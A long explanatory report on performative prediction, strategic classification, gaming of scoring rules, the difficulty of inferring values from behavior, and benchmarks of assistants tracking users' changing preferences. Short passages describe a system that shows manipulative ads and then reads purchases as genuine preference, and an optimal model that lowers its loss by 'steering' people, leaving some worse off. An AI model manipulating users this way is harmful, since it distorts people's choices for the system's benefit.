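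*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) argues that changes in the estimated encoder don't necessarily show that the user has changed. The decoder affects where the cursor goes, so it also affects the situations from which researchers estimate the encoder. Suppose a user tenses her arm by 1 unit for every centimeter between the cursor and the target, up to a maximum of 5. With a poor decoder, the cursor stays 10 centimeters away, and the estimated rule is 0.5 units per centimeter. With a better decoder, the cursor stays 4 centimeters away and the estimate doubles to 1, even though her rule hasn't changed.

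This example works because her response has a maximum. If her response were linear and her random variation unrelated to the cursor's position, getting closer to the target would not by itself shift the estimate. Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite case, in which the user changes but the estimate stays the same. It assumes that either her changes cancel out within the period analyzed or the data vary too little to reveal them. The proof therefore shows that the method can miss adaptation, but not that it did so in this experiment.

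The objection also affects what researchers can infer about the user's goals. In the game model, she weighs accuracy against effort, but Waggoner points out that several weightings or learning rules could produce the same estimates. If she tenses her muscles less, she may have come to care more about saving effort, or she may have found an easier way to move the cursor.

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which would help separate the user's response from the effects of the loop. Longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often could also help distinguish temporary from lasting adaptation. The exoskeleton experiment used a simpler check. It repeated the same generic setting throughout training, so a lasting fall in energy use with that setting was good evidence that the wearer had adapted. If the researchers had also asked people to rate their comfort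 each time, they could have seen whether the early dislike faded as energy use fell or only later.

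## Formal models: performative prediction and strategic classification

In most of the cases so far, a system acted on a model of how people behave, and the people then behaved differently. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proposed a general theory of this loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

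*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Suppose publishing a forecast p leads to an outcome R(p), with both between 0 and 1. If R has no jumps, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, so at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it.

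### A map from models to data

Unlike these forecasts, a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, based on her features x, such as income or past clicks. The outcome y might be whether she repays a loan. Let θ be the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and let the loss ℓ(z; θ) measure how wrong the model is about a data point z = (x, y). Engineers usually look for the θ with the lowest average loss on data from one fixed source, so they again assume stationarity.

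Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed source with a distribution map, D, which gives the data that people produce under each deployed model. They judge a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the data. This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

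θ_S = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_S)

If engineers retrain a stable model on data collected after people have responded to it, they get the same model back, so stability is easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the new data never give engineers a reason to change it, even though a different model might have done better once people had responded to that one.

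The theory also uses a number, ε, to bound how strongly people respond to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if moving the model's parameters by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most εd, so if ε is 0, nobody responds. The earth mover's distance measures the change in the distribution. It is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

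### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two ideas with a biased coin. Each flip has a feature x, which is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

The model predicts 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The number μ is the effect of x by itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. As a human example, suppose x is 1 for students with good grades and −1 for those with poor ones, heads means passing an exam, and students do better when their teachers expect them to.

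Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.2. Before anyone sees a forecast, 60% of the good students pass, so the first model learns θ = 0.1. Once teachers see its forecasts, 62% pass, and retraining gives θ = 0.12. Each round follows the rule

next θ = 0.1 + 0.2 · θ

The sequence continues with 0.124 and 0.1248 and settles at 0.125, or μ/(1 − ε) in general. But this isn't the best model. Working out the average squared error gives

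PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167.

| | Retrained until stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Forecast for good students | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Good students who pass | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Poor students who pass | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, while the optimal model exaggerates by more than three percentage points. The optimal model still has the lower loss, because its exaggeration pushes results away from 50%, where they are hardest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, learning (fitting the data as they are) and steering (moving people so that the data become easier to fit). Going from 0.125 to 0.167 would add 0.0017 to the loss if the students stayed as they were, but their response subtracts 0.0028.

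Steering can also leave people worse off. Slightly fewer of the poor students pass under the optimal model, and this lowers the loss because their failures have become easier to predict.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. Their condition involves two properties of the loss. The first, γ, is the least by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit that θ moves, so a large γ means a sharply curved loss with a well-defined minimum. The second, L, is the most by which that slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining converges if

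ε < γ / L

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ.

To see why, take two models that are a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss on the two sets of data differ by at most Lεd. At the θ that is best for the first set, the slope on that set is zero, so the slope on the second set is at most Lεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the best θ for the second set is at most Lεd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. If this factor is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one resting point, and repeated retraining approaches it from any start. In the coin example, γ and L are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the gap shrinks from 0.125 to 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001.

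Without such conditions, retraining can go on forever without settling. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0. A traffic app could alternate in the same way if it sent everyone to whichever road was empty the day before. Perdomo and colleagues also found that if the loss is linear, retraining can jump back and forth however weakly people respond.

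Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, under similar conditions, any stable model lies close to the optimal one, and the gap shrinks in proportion to ε. So retraining is a reasonable strategy when people respond only a little. Engineers can also help it settle by penalizing large parameters, which makes the loss more sharply curved. But they rarely know ε beforehand, and the theorem doesn't give its value for drivers or music listeners. The paper's bank simulation started from real credit records but calculated the applicants' reactions from a formula, so it illustrates the theorem without testing how people behave.

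### Paying to change a score

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. It assumes that people respond because they want a favorable decision, and that they will change their features if the decision is worth the effort or expense. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea with the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to choose its students, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

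They model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant, whose true features are x, then presents whichever features x′ give the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of changing x to x′. The Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly according to their original features. This is a Stackelberg game, like the one between the merging car and the driver behind it, and the Jury's best move is the performatively optimal model.

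Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, being refused is worth 0, and raising her credit score costs her 0.01 per point. She will raise it by up to 100 points to get the loan. (Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so people in their version will accept a cost of up to 2.) A bank wants to lend only to people whose true score is at least 600. If it sets the cutoff at 600, applicants with true scores of 500 or more will get loans. If it sets the cutoff at 700, only those with true scores of 600 or more will get loans, as the bank wanted. But an applicant with a true score of 650 then has to raise her score by 50 points, at a cost of 0.50, to get a loan she was already qualified for.

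Retraining may not find this cutoff. Suppose the bank starts at 600, true scores are evenly spread, and the bank later sees who was really creditworthy. It finds many applicants at exactly 600, most of them bad risks, so it raises the cutoff slightly to exclude them. Applicants then raise their scores to match. This continues until the cutoff reaches about 650, where half of the applicants at the cutoff are good risks and excluding them is no longer profitable. The rule is now stable, but the bank still lends to people with true scores between 550 and 600.

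Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a harder case, chosen to show how retraining can fail. A program predicts an outcome from three behaviors, and the most informative one is also the cheapest to change. They compared retraining with a "strategy-robust" rule that takes people's costs into account from the start:

| Rule | Error if nobody reacts | Error once people react |
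|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Strategy-robust | 9.2 | 1.9 |

These retrained rules used data from all earlier rounds. When the program used only the latest round, it never settled, and alternated between relying heavily on the easily changed behavior and hardly using it. The robust rule needs good estimates of the costs of changing behavior. When the estimates were double the true costs and ignored how changing one behavior affects the cost of changing another, the rule's error was 10.8. This was worse than the error after two or three rounds of retraining, but far better than the standard rule's.

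The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases in which each set of features has its own price and people pay only the difference when they change, as when someone with 50 books buys another 50 to have 100. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. No fast method can always find even these unless P = PLS, which would make a whole class of apparently hard search problems easy.

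### Gaming and real improvement

Raising the cutoff to 700 makes sense only if the extra points are unrelated to whether applicants will repay. Hardt and colleagues build this assumption into their game by judging the Jury's decisions against people's original features. They call it gaming when people use methods that aren't dishonest but give them an advantage the rule's designer didn't intend. An applicant who borrows from her sister to clear her credit card for the week of the application is gaming the score, while one who pays off the card for good has probably become a better risk, which is real improvement.

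If all the applicants who moved up had really improved, the original cutoff of 600 would have been right, and a bank that raised it to 700 would refuse people who could repay. The bank can't tell from scores alone whether applicants really improved, because scores cluster at the cutoff either way. It needs to see how people repay after they have changed.

Both kinds of change appear in the earlier cases. The drivers who nudged the wheel while looking elsewhere produced the signal of attention without paying attention, whereas the exoskeleton wearers used less energy because they had learned to walk better. Whether a change counts as gaming depends on what the designer wants to predict, not on what the person intended. For example, a patient who takes more steps only to score well on her insurer's fitness app may still become healthier.

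Björkegren and colleagues point out that even pure gaming may improve predictions if the people who find it easiest to change a behavior are the ones the designer is looking for. For example, an employer learns little from applicants' answers to a tedious online form, but may learn something from who finishes it.

### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Some lenders in Kenya use records of how people use their phones to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that works similarly and used it to test strategy-robust rules on people who had a reason to game them. As far as they know, this was the first such test.

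For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), researchers recruited smartphone owners in Nairobi, 1,557 people according to the 2020 version of the study. An app recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Each week, according to the online appendix, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of task. In control weeks, people received 50 shillings without having to change anything. In other weeks, the app paid for one behavior, for example 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. Later in the study, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had some trait, such as a high income. Some participants saw the exact formula behind the guess, with sliders to try out different amounts of calling and texting, while others knew only the trait.

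The weeks with a single paid behavior allowed the researchers to estimate how costly each behavior is to change. In their model, a person who would naturally make x₀ calls a week bears a cost of ½k(x − x₀)² if she makes x calls instead. If the app pays her b per call, she does best with

x = x₀ + b/k

The estimated k was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, with money in cents. An extra cent per text would therefore lead to roughly 29 more texts a week, but an extra cent per call would lead to only about 2 more calls. The ratio 1/k corresponds to the sensitivity ε, because it is the change in a behavior per unit change in the rule's weight on that behavior. By estimating k, the researchers had in effect measured part of a distribution map.

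They then chose a rule that would predict people's traits well after everyone had adjusted to it. Such a rule gives less weight to behaviors that are easy to change, even if they were informative before. When people saw the formula, the performance of standard rules fell by 23%, compared with 9.3% for the robust ones. The loss from disclosing the formula was therefore 59% smaller, but the standard error was 19 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. The experiment suggests that a lender could publish its rule and lose less accuracy than it might fear, although companies often argue that they must keep such formulas secret to prevent gaming.

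The fitted model predicted that publishing the formula would raise the robust rule's typical error only from $3.58 to $3.59 for income, and by a similarly tiny amount for intelligence. The measured loss, averaged over the traits and rules in the experiment, was clearly larger. People may have changed their behavior in ways that the model left out.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about adaptation. Each task lasted a week, so the experiment measured participants' first response to a rule, not what they would do after months of practice. All the changes in behavior were also gaming, because they didn't affect the underlying trait. Sending more texts, for example, doesn't raise anyone's income. The researchers excluded behaviors that could affect the trait itself, and their method would need an extra term to handle them.

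### People who remember

In the basic distribution map, a given model θ always produces the same distribution of data, D(θ), whether engineers deploy it for the first time or the tenth. But people change their behavior even when the model stays the same. Over a month, drivers increasingly let go of the wheel although Autopilot's reminders followed the same rule, and drivers who repeatedly met the same merging car learned to get past it. In these cases there is no single D(θ), unless it stands for what people do after they have finished learning.

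Lee and Zrnic explain in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) that versions of the theory with memory can represent delayed responses, because they let earlier deployments influence the current data. In the exam example, suppose that each term, students' results move only a quarter of the way toward the level that the current forecasts would eventually produce. When the school deploys θ = 0.1, the effect of x on passing will eventually rise from 0.1 to 0.12, but after one term it has reached only 0.105. An engineer who mistook this for the full response would estimate ε as 0.05 instead of 0.2, and would then calculate the best θ as 0.111 instead of 0.167.

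Retraining every term still leads to 0.125, but the gap now shrinks by a fifth each term instead of by four fifths. The end point is the same because students' eventual response depends only on the model in use. This may not be true of people who have learned something lasting. If Tesla changed the timing of its reminders and later changed it back, drivers who remembered the old timing would not start again as beginners. A theory with memory can include drivers' knowledge in the current state, but someone still has to specify how that knowledge grows and whether it fades. The 2025 driving study faced the same difficulty with its hidden quantity φ.

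People also respond to their beliefs about a model, which may be inaccurate. In the music-player experiment, every listener heard random songs, but how often they pressed the buttons depended on what they had read. A map from deployed models to data would therefore need several outputs for the same model. Strategic classification avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows the rule. That assumption was realistic for the Kenyans who saw the formula, but it seldom is for people using an app at home.

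### Change from outside

Behavior also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic added such changes to the theory in June 2026. In their version, the data in round t are a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) · D(θ) + w_t · P_t

Here P_t stands for data that the model doesn't influence, and w_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of all the data that P_t makes up. In the exam example, w_t might be the share of students whose teachers never see the forecasts, and P_t might be those students' results, which change as the curriculum changes.

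A large outside share helps retraining in one way and hurts it in another. Since fewer people react to the model, retraining can tolerate stronger reactions from those who do, and the condition for convergence becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − w)L)

where w is the smallest outside share in any round. If half the students are out of reach in every round, the gap in the exam example shrinks by a factor of 10 each time instead of 5. But the stable model now moves as P_t changes, so retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total extra loss from always being slightly behind grows at most in proportion to the distance that the stable model travels. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow change from outside but may do badly when the change is fast and unpredictable.

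The formula assumes that outside events don't change how people react to the model. A rise in fuel prices might make drivers more willing to follow a navigation app's cheapest route, which would change D, and the formula holds D fixed. The theorem also does not separate changes in behavior by cause. Engineers can retrain without knowing whether users behave differently because of the app or because of the school holidays. This is an advantage if they only want accurate predictions, but a reward learner has to interpret the two kinds of change differently.

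### Finding the effect of a prediction

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when ordinary records are enough to tell how much of an outcome a model has caused. They assume that a prediction may change a person's outcome but not her features. They want to know the prediction's causal effect, meaning what would happen to someone with given features if the model predicted something else for her.

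Records from a single fixed model generally can't answer it. Suppose the school has used θ = 0.125 for years, and 62.5% of its good students pass. This fits μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, but it fits μ = 0.125 and ε = 0 (where the forecasts have no effect) or μ = 0.075 and ε = 0.4 just as well. The best θ is 0.167 in the first case, 0.125 in the second and 0.375 in the third. More data from the same model won't narrow this down, because every good student gets the same forecast, so we can't separate the effect of her grades from that of the forecast. Comparing results before and after a change of model would help, but only if nothing else had changed.

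Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the effect is identifiable:

- The model adds some randomness to its predictions. If it randomly forecasts 60% for half of the good students and 65% for the rest, and they pass 62% and 63% of the time, then a difference of five points in the forecast causes one point in the results, so ε is 0.2.
- The model makes only a few distinct predictions, such as "likely to pass" and "unlikely to pass". Students just above and just below the dividing line are nearly alike but get different forecasts, so a jump in their results at the line is probably an effect of the forecast.
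- The model is more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes. If grades affect results smoothly but the forecasts have odd bumps, similar bumps in the results reveal the forecasts' influence.

All three require storing the predictions along with the data, which the researchers say would mean rethinking how organizations usually collect data. The second and third also depend on assumptions about how features affect outcomes. Randomization is the safest, but it means deliberately giving some people worse predictions.

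The results don't apply directly to most of the cases in earlier sections. In those cases people changed a feature, which is something the system observes in order to infer something else, such as a like, a nudge of the wheel or a terse message. Strategic classification covers changed features, but usually assumes that the link between people's original features and the outcome stays the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave the question of identifiability when both the features and this link can change to later work.

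### Accurate predictions, unknown values

A model can be stable, and even optimal, without any information about what people want. The streaming app in the first section is stable once it predicts that the listener will press "like" 40% of the time, although she enjoys the song as much as when the figure was 73%. Designers could replace the prediction error in the loss with a measure of how well off people are, and the definitions of risk, stability and optimality would still apply. But to write that measure, they would first have to know what people value.

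Knowing the whole distribution map wouldn't reveal people's values either. One applicant might value a loan at $1,000 and need $10 worth of effort to gain each point on her credit score. Another might value the loan at $2,000 but find the forms confusing, so each point takes her $20 worth of effort. Each will raise her score by up to 100 points to reach the cutoff, so if they start with the same score, they will produce the same data under every cutoff. The bank could choose the ideal cutoff and still not know that the second applicant values the loan twice as much. The map also describes a population, so opposite changes in different people can cancel out.

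Björkegren and colleagues could separate the value of an action from its cost because they set the value themselves. They paid people for certain actions (3 shillings for an evening text, for example), varied the payments at random, and assumed a shilling was worth the same to everyone. They then estimated the cost from how much people changed their behavior. In reward learning, the value is unknown, and inferring it from behavior would require knowing how much effort each action takes and what people expect to get in return.

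Engineers could find out part of this by truthfully telling some of the streaming app's listeners that liking a song no longer affects what they hear next. If the listener believes this and goes back to pressing the button 73% of the time, she had been avoiding the imitations, and the song is still worth 1 to her.

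## Whether behavior can show that values have changed

The listener in the first section used to press "like" on a song 73% of the time and now presses it 40% of the time. She may have tired of the song, or she may enjoy it as much as ever and want to avoid the imitations that follow a like. An observer can't tell which from how often she presses it. There is also a more general argument that no record of behavior can show a change in values unless the observer assumes something about how people make choices.

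### From behavior to values, step by step

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the argument for a person at a single time. They describe her with a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her reward function into behavior. The planner includes her skill, her biases and her false beliefs. Together, the two produce her policy π, so that p(R) = π. Extended to a change over time, the argument goes as follows:

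1. What a person does depends on both her reward function and her planner.
2. An observer can record what she does, but neither of the two things that produce it.
3. For every reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behavior on record.
4. So unless the observer assumes something about the planner, the record rules out no reward function.
5. If this holds both before and after her behavior changes, the two records can't show whether her reward function changed.

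Step 3 holds because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π is compatible with every reward function.

More plausible planners can leave the same doubt. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he probably has the tens. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

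Some other ambiguities in reward learning are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves a person's best choices the same, so mistaking the doubled rewards for the original ones does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could still be uncertain about the planner.

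*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about this result, compares it with physics. It argues that if two physical theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. A reward learner differs because it acts on what it infers. The app could use either explanation to predict the listener's presses, but it also has to decide whether to play the song.

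### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of something. They give three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that are absurd but very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the listener |
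|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs her actual behavior | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does the worst possible thing every time |

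Any pair that explains her behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines of code than that minimum.

A sensible explanation probably needs many more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper would need to include the size of this effect, which seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are therefore more complex than degenerate ones, but they don't prove it.

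"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner that uses it to choose actions. The paper proves that if you start with any sensible pair, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of what the reward function favors, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The proof assumes a programming language that can express simple operations briefly. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who loves music from one who hates it and always acts against that preference.

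The streaming app's mistake resembles the second degenerate pair. The learner can make the Boltzmann formula fit any press rate between 0 and 100% by adjusting the song's value, so the perfect fit at a value of −0.41 is not evidence that she dislikes the song.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

An observer therefore needs some assumption about how people choose, but it may be a modest one. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a learner work out the rest from data.

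One such assumption is that the learner knows what a person is trying to do in some tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes using these tasks to estimate the person's biases, then applying the estimates where her goal is unknown. The image-copying experiment with DALL-E had a known goal. The method fails if people plan differently in the tasks with known goals, for instance by taking more care when there is a bonus.

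The learner doesn't have to assume that people are rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows about her optimism can infer more about her preferences than it could about the rational person's.

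Economists have long inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people do the best they can given what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study estimated what buyers wanted from their choices under the high tax, then predicted what they would buy under lower ones. The tax had hardly varied, so past sales alone couldn't have shown how buyers would respond to a lower one. The prediction assumes that a lower tax would change what people buy but not what they want from a car.

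Such assumptions can still be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how far a person may depart from each standard model of behavior before a learner draws false conclusions about her reward function. Someone who adapts to the learner may start within these limits and later move outside them.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioral model as a function f from reward functions to policies, where f includes the results of each action. Suppose an observer records f₁(R₁) before a person's behavior changes and f₂(R₂) afterward. If only f changed, the person adapted her behavior, and if only R changed, her values changed. An assumption used to interpret the change has to distinguish these cases. An observer who can restore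 the original f can compare R₁ with R₂ directly.

### The "like" button in private mode

The streaming company could try to bring back the original f by adding a private mode in which likes train nothing, and telling the listener so. Two explanations of her new press rate then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Value of the song | Cost of pressing | Presses in ordinary mode | Presses in private mode |
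|---|---|---|---|---|
| She withholds likes | 1 | 1.41 | 40% | 73% |
| Her taste has changed | −0.41 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Under the first explanation, her dislike of the imitations affects whether she presses the button. This effect disappears in private mode, leaving only the song's value. Under the second explanation, there is no such effect to remove. A short test can be enough to choose between the two. If she presses the button on 15 of 20 plays in private mode, that result is about 150 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second.

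A result in between would be harder to interpret. A press rate of 55% in private mode implies a value of 0.2, so she may like the song less than before. But she may also still value the song at 1 and not quite believe the company, which would leave a cost of 0.8. A rate of 40% could likewise come from complete disbelief or from habit.

The private mode doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Someone could still insist that the listener wants nothing and presses by reflex, 73% of the time in one mode and 40% in the other. The test rules this out only if we assume that switching modes changes what a press does but not her taste in music. Most people would probably accept this modest assumption.

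The company also has to keep its promise. If it used the private likes to improve her recommendations, she might notice and start withholding likes there too, and the test would stop working.

### Other ways to separate adapted behavior from changed values

The private mode withdraws one part of the system, its response to likes. There are several other tests, each with an assumption of its own:

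| Test | What to look for | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system or its response | Her old behavior returns | Tactics change back faster than values | Habits outlast the system |
| Randomize what people are told about the system | Groups act differently | The information changes only their beliefs | People doubt it, or try to please the researcher |
| Observe choices outside the system | These choices have stayed the same | The same values govern both settings | Habits spread to other settings |
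| Ask about outcomes | Her answers have stayed the same | She knows what she wants and says so | Answers depend on wording, or she uses them to steer the system |
| Compare people who joined at different times | Long-time users differ from new ones | The groups were alike when they joined | Dissatisfied users leave |

The withdrawal test can falsely indicate a change in values or miss a real one. Drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances off the road after returning to manual control. An observer who tested them on the first day might have concluded that they cared less about safety. Waiting longer would give the habit time to fade, but values can also change in the meantime. A person who came to love jazz because a café played it every morning might lose the taste after the café closes, and an observer could wrongly conclude that listening to jazz had only been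 a tactic.

Randomizing the information works well for showing that people adapt, as in the music-player experiment, but it can't detect a change in taste that affects all groups equally.

To study the listener's choices outside the system, a researcher might look at which concerts she goes to or what she plays at a friend's house. Another streaming app would be a poor source if it also learns from likes, because she would have the same reason to withhold likes there.

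Questions to users should be about results rather than buttons. "Would you like to hear this song tomorrow?" is more useful than "Would you press 'like'?", because the answer to the second depends on what the user thinks a like does. But even good questions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which merely changing the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

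Comparing people who joined at different times also helps rule out outside events as the cause of a difference in behavior. Suppose that on the same day, people who joined a year ago press "like" on 40% of plays, and people who joined this week do so on 73%. A change of season or a scandal about the singer would affect both groups, so neither is likely to explain the gap. The gap suggests that using the app changed people, but it doesn't show whether their tactics or their taste changed.

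Adding the private mode can separate a change in taste from withheld likes. If long-time users press the button 60% of the time in private mode, the song is now worth 0.41 to them. A change in taste then accounts for 0.59 of their total drop from 1 to −0.41, and withholding likes accounts for 0.81. The new users serve as a check, because they should press 73% of the time in both modes. If they press less in private mode, perhaps because a like with no effect seems pointless, the company has to allow for this before interpreting the long-time users' behavior.

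Every test except asking people depends on a difference in the system, in what people believe about it, or in how long they have used it. Data from a system that never changes may not be enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) analyzes games between a leader and a follower, like the one between the merging car and the driver. It shows that watching one fixed pair of policies can fail to identify the follower's reward function, or even a reward function that leads to nearly the same best responses.

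### When a system causes the change on purpose

Advertising is harder to handle, because the system may be trying to change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative ads and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. They give three readings of such a case:

- The person is rational throughout, and after the ad she wants the product.
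- The ad has overridden her judgment, but by coincidence her wants have changed to match what she now does.
- The ad has overridden her judgment, and she still wants what she wanted before.

All three fit her purchases equally well. Their model leaves out the listener's case, in which a person stays rational and keeps her values but learns something new. An ad can also work this way, for example by telling a shopper that a product is cheaper than she thought.

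Withdrawing the ads would help identify some of these cases. If she stops buying the product and regrets having bought it, the third reading becomes more plausible. If she keeps buying it, she may have come to want it, formed a habit or learned that it is good. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the first two readings very unlikely, but they base this on what they already believe about people, not on the data.

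### Benchmarks with changing preferences

In 2026, several research groups published tests of whether AI assistants can keep up with a user's changing preferences. The largest study in this report is *HorizonBench*, by Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026). They point out that a real conversation history can fit several sequences of preferences, so nobody can know which sequence is correct. They avoid this problem by having a program choose the preferences first and then generate conversations to match.

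Each of the 360 simulated users has a six-month history of about 4,300 turns. Each life event in the history has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, a woman who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The tested model reads the history and picks which of five replies best suits the user. One of the five may be based on an old preference.

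The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all answered incorrectly without the history. When models made mistakes on changed preferences, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the wrong options. They were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are small, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than the changes in preferences, such as having to find the relevant preference in a long history.

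Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a smaller test of 200 questions when given the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This is better evidence that the models had trouble inferring a new preference from an event. The inference isn't always certain for people either. In a check of 60 questions, most annotators agreed with the intended new preference on 86.7% of them.

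To set realistic rates of change, the researchers asked 160 people to rate their preferences repeatedly over 13 weeks, including before and after experiences they had planned. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of six related ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure is not adjusted for ratings that would have moved without the experience. A rating can also change because a person's beliefs changed, as when a first hiking trip shows them that they already had a taste for hiking.

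Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether assistants notice when an old preference has become doubtful. One of their examples is a user who says she likes savory food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. A program planned such changes in advance for 250 simulated people. Eight models then wrote replies, and the researchers scored whether each reply used a suitable strategy, such as acting on the preference or asking about it:

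| State of the preference | Suitable when choosing from four replies | Suitable when writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

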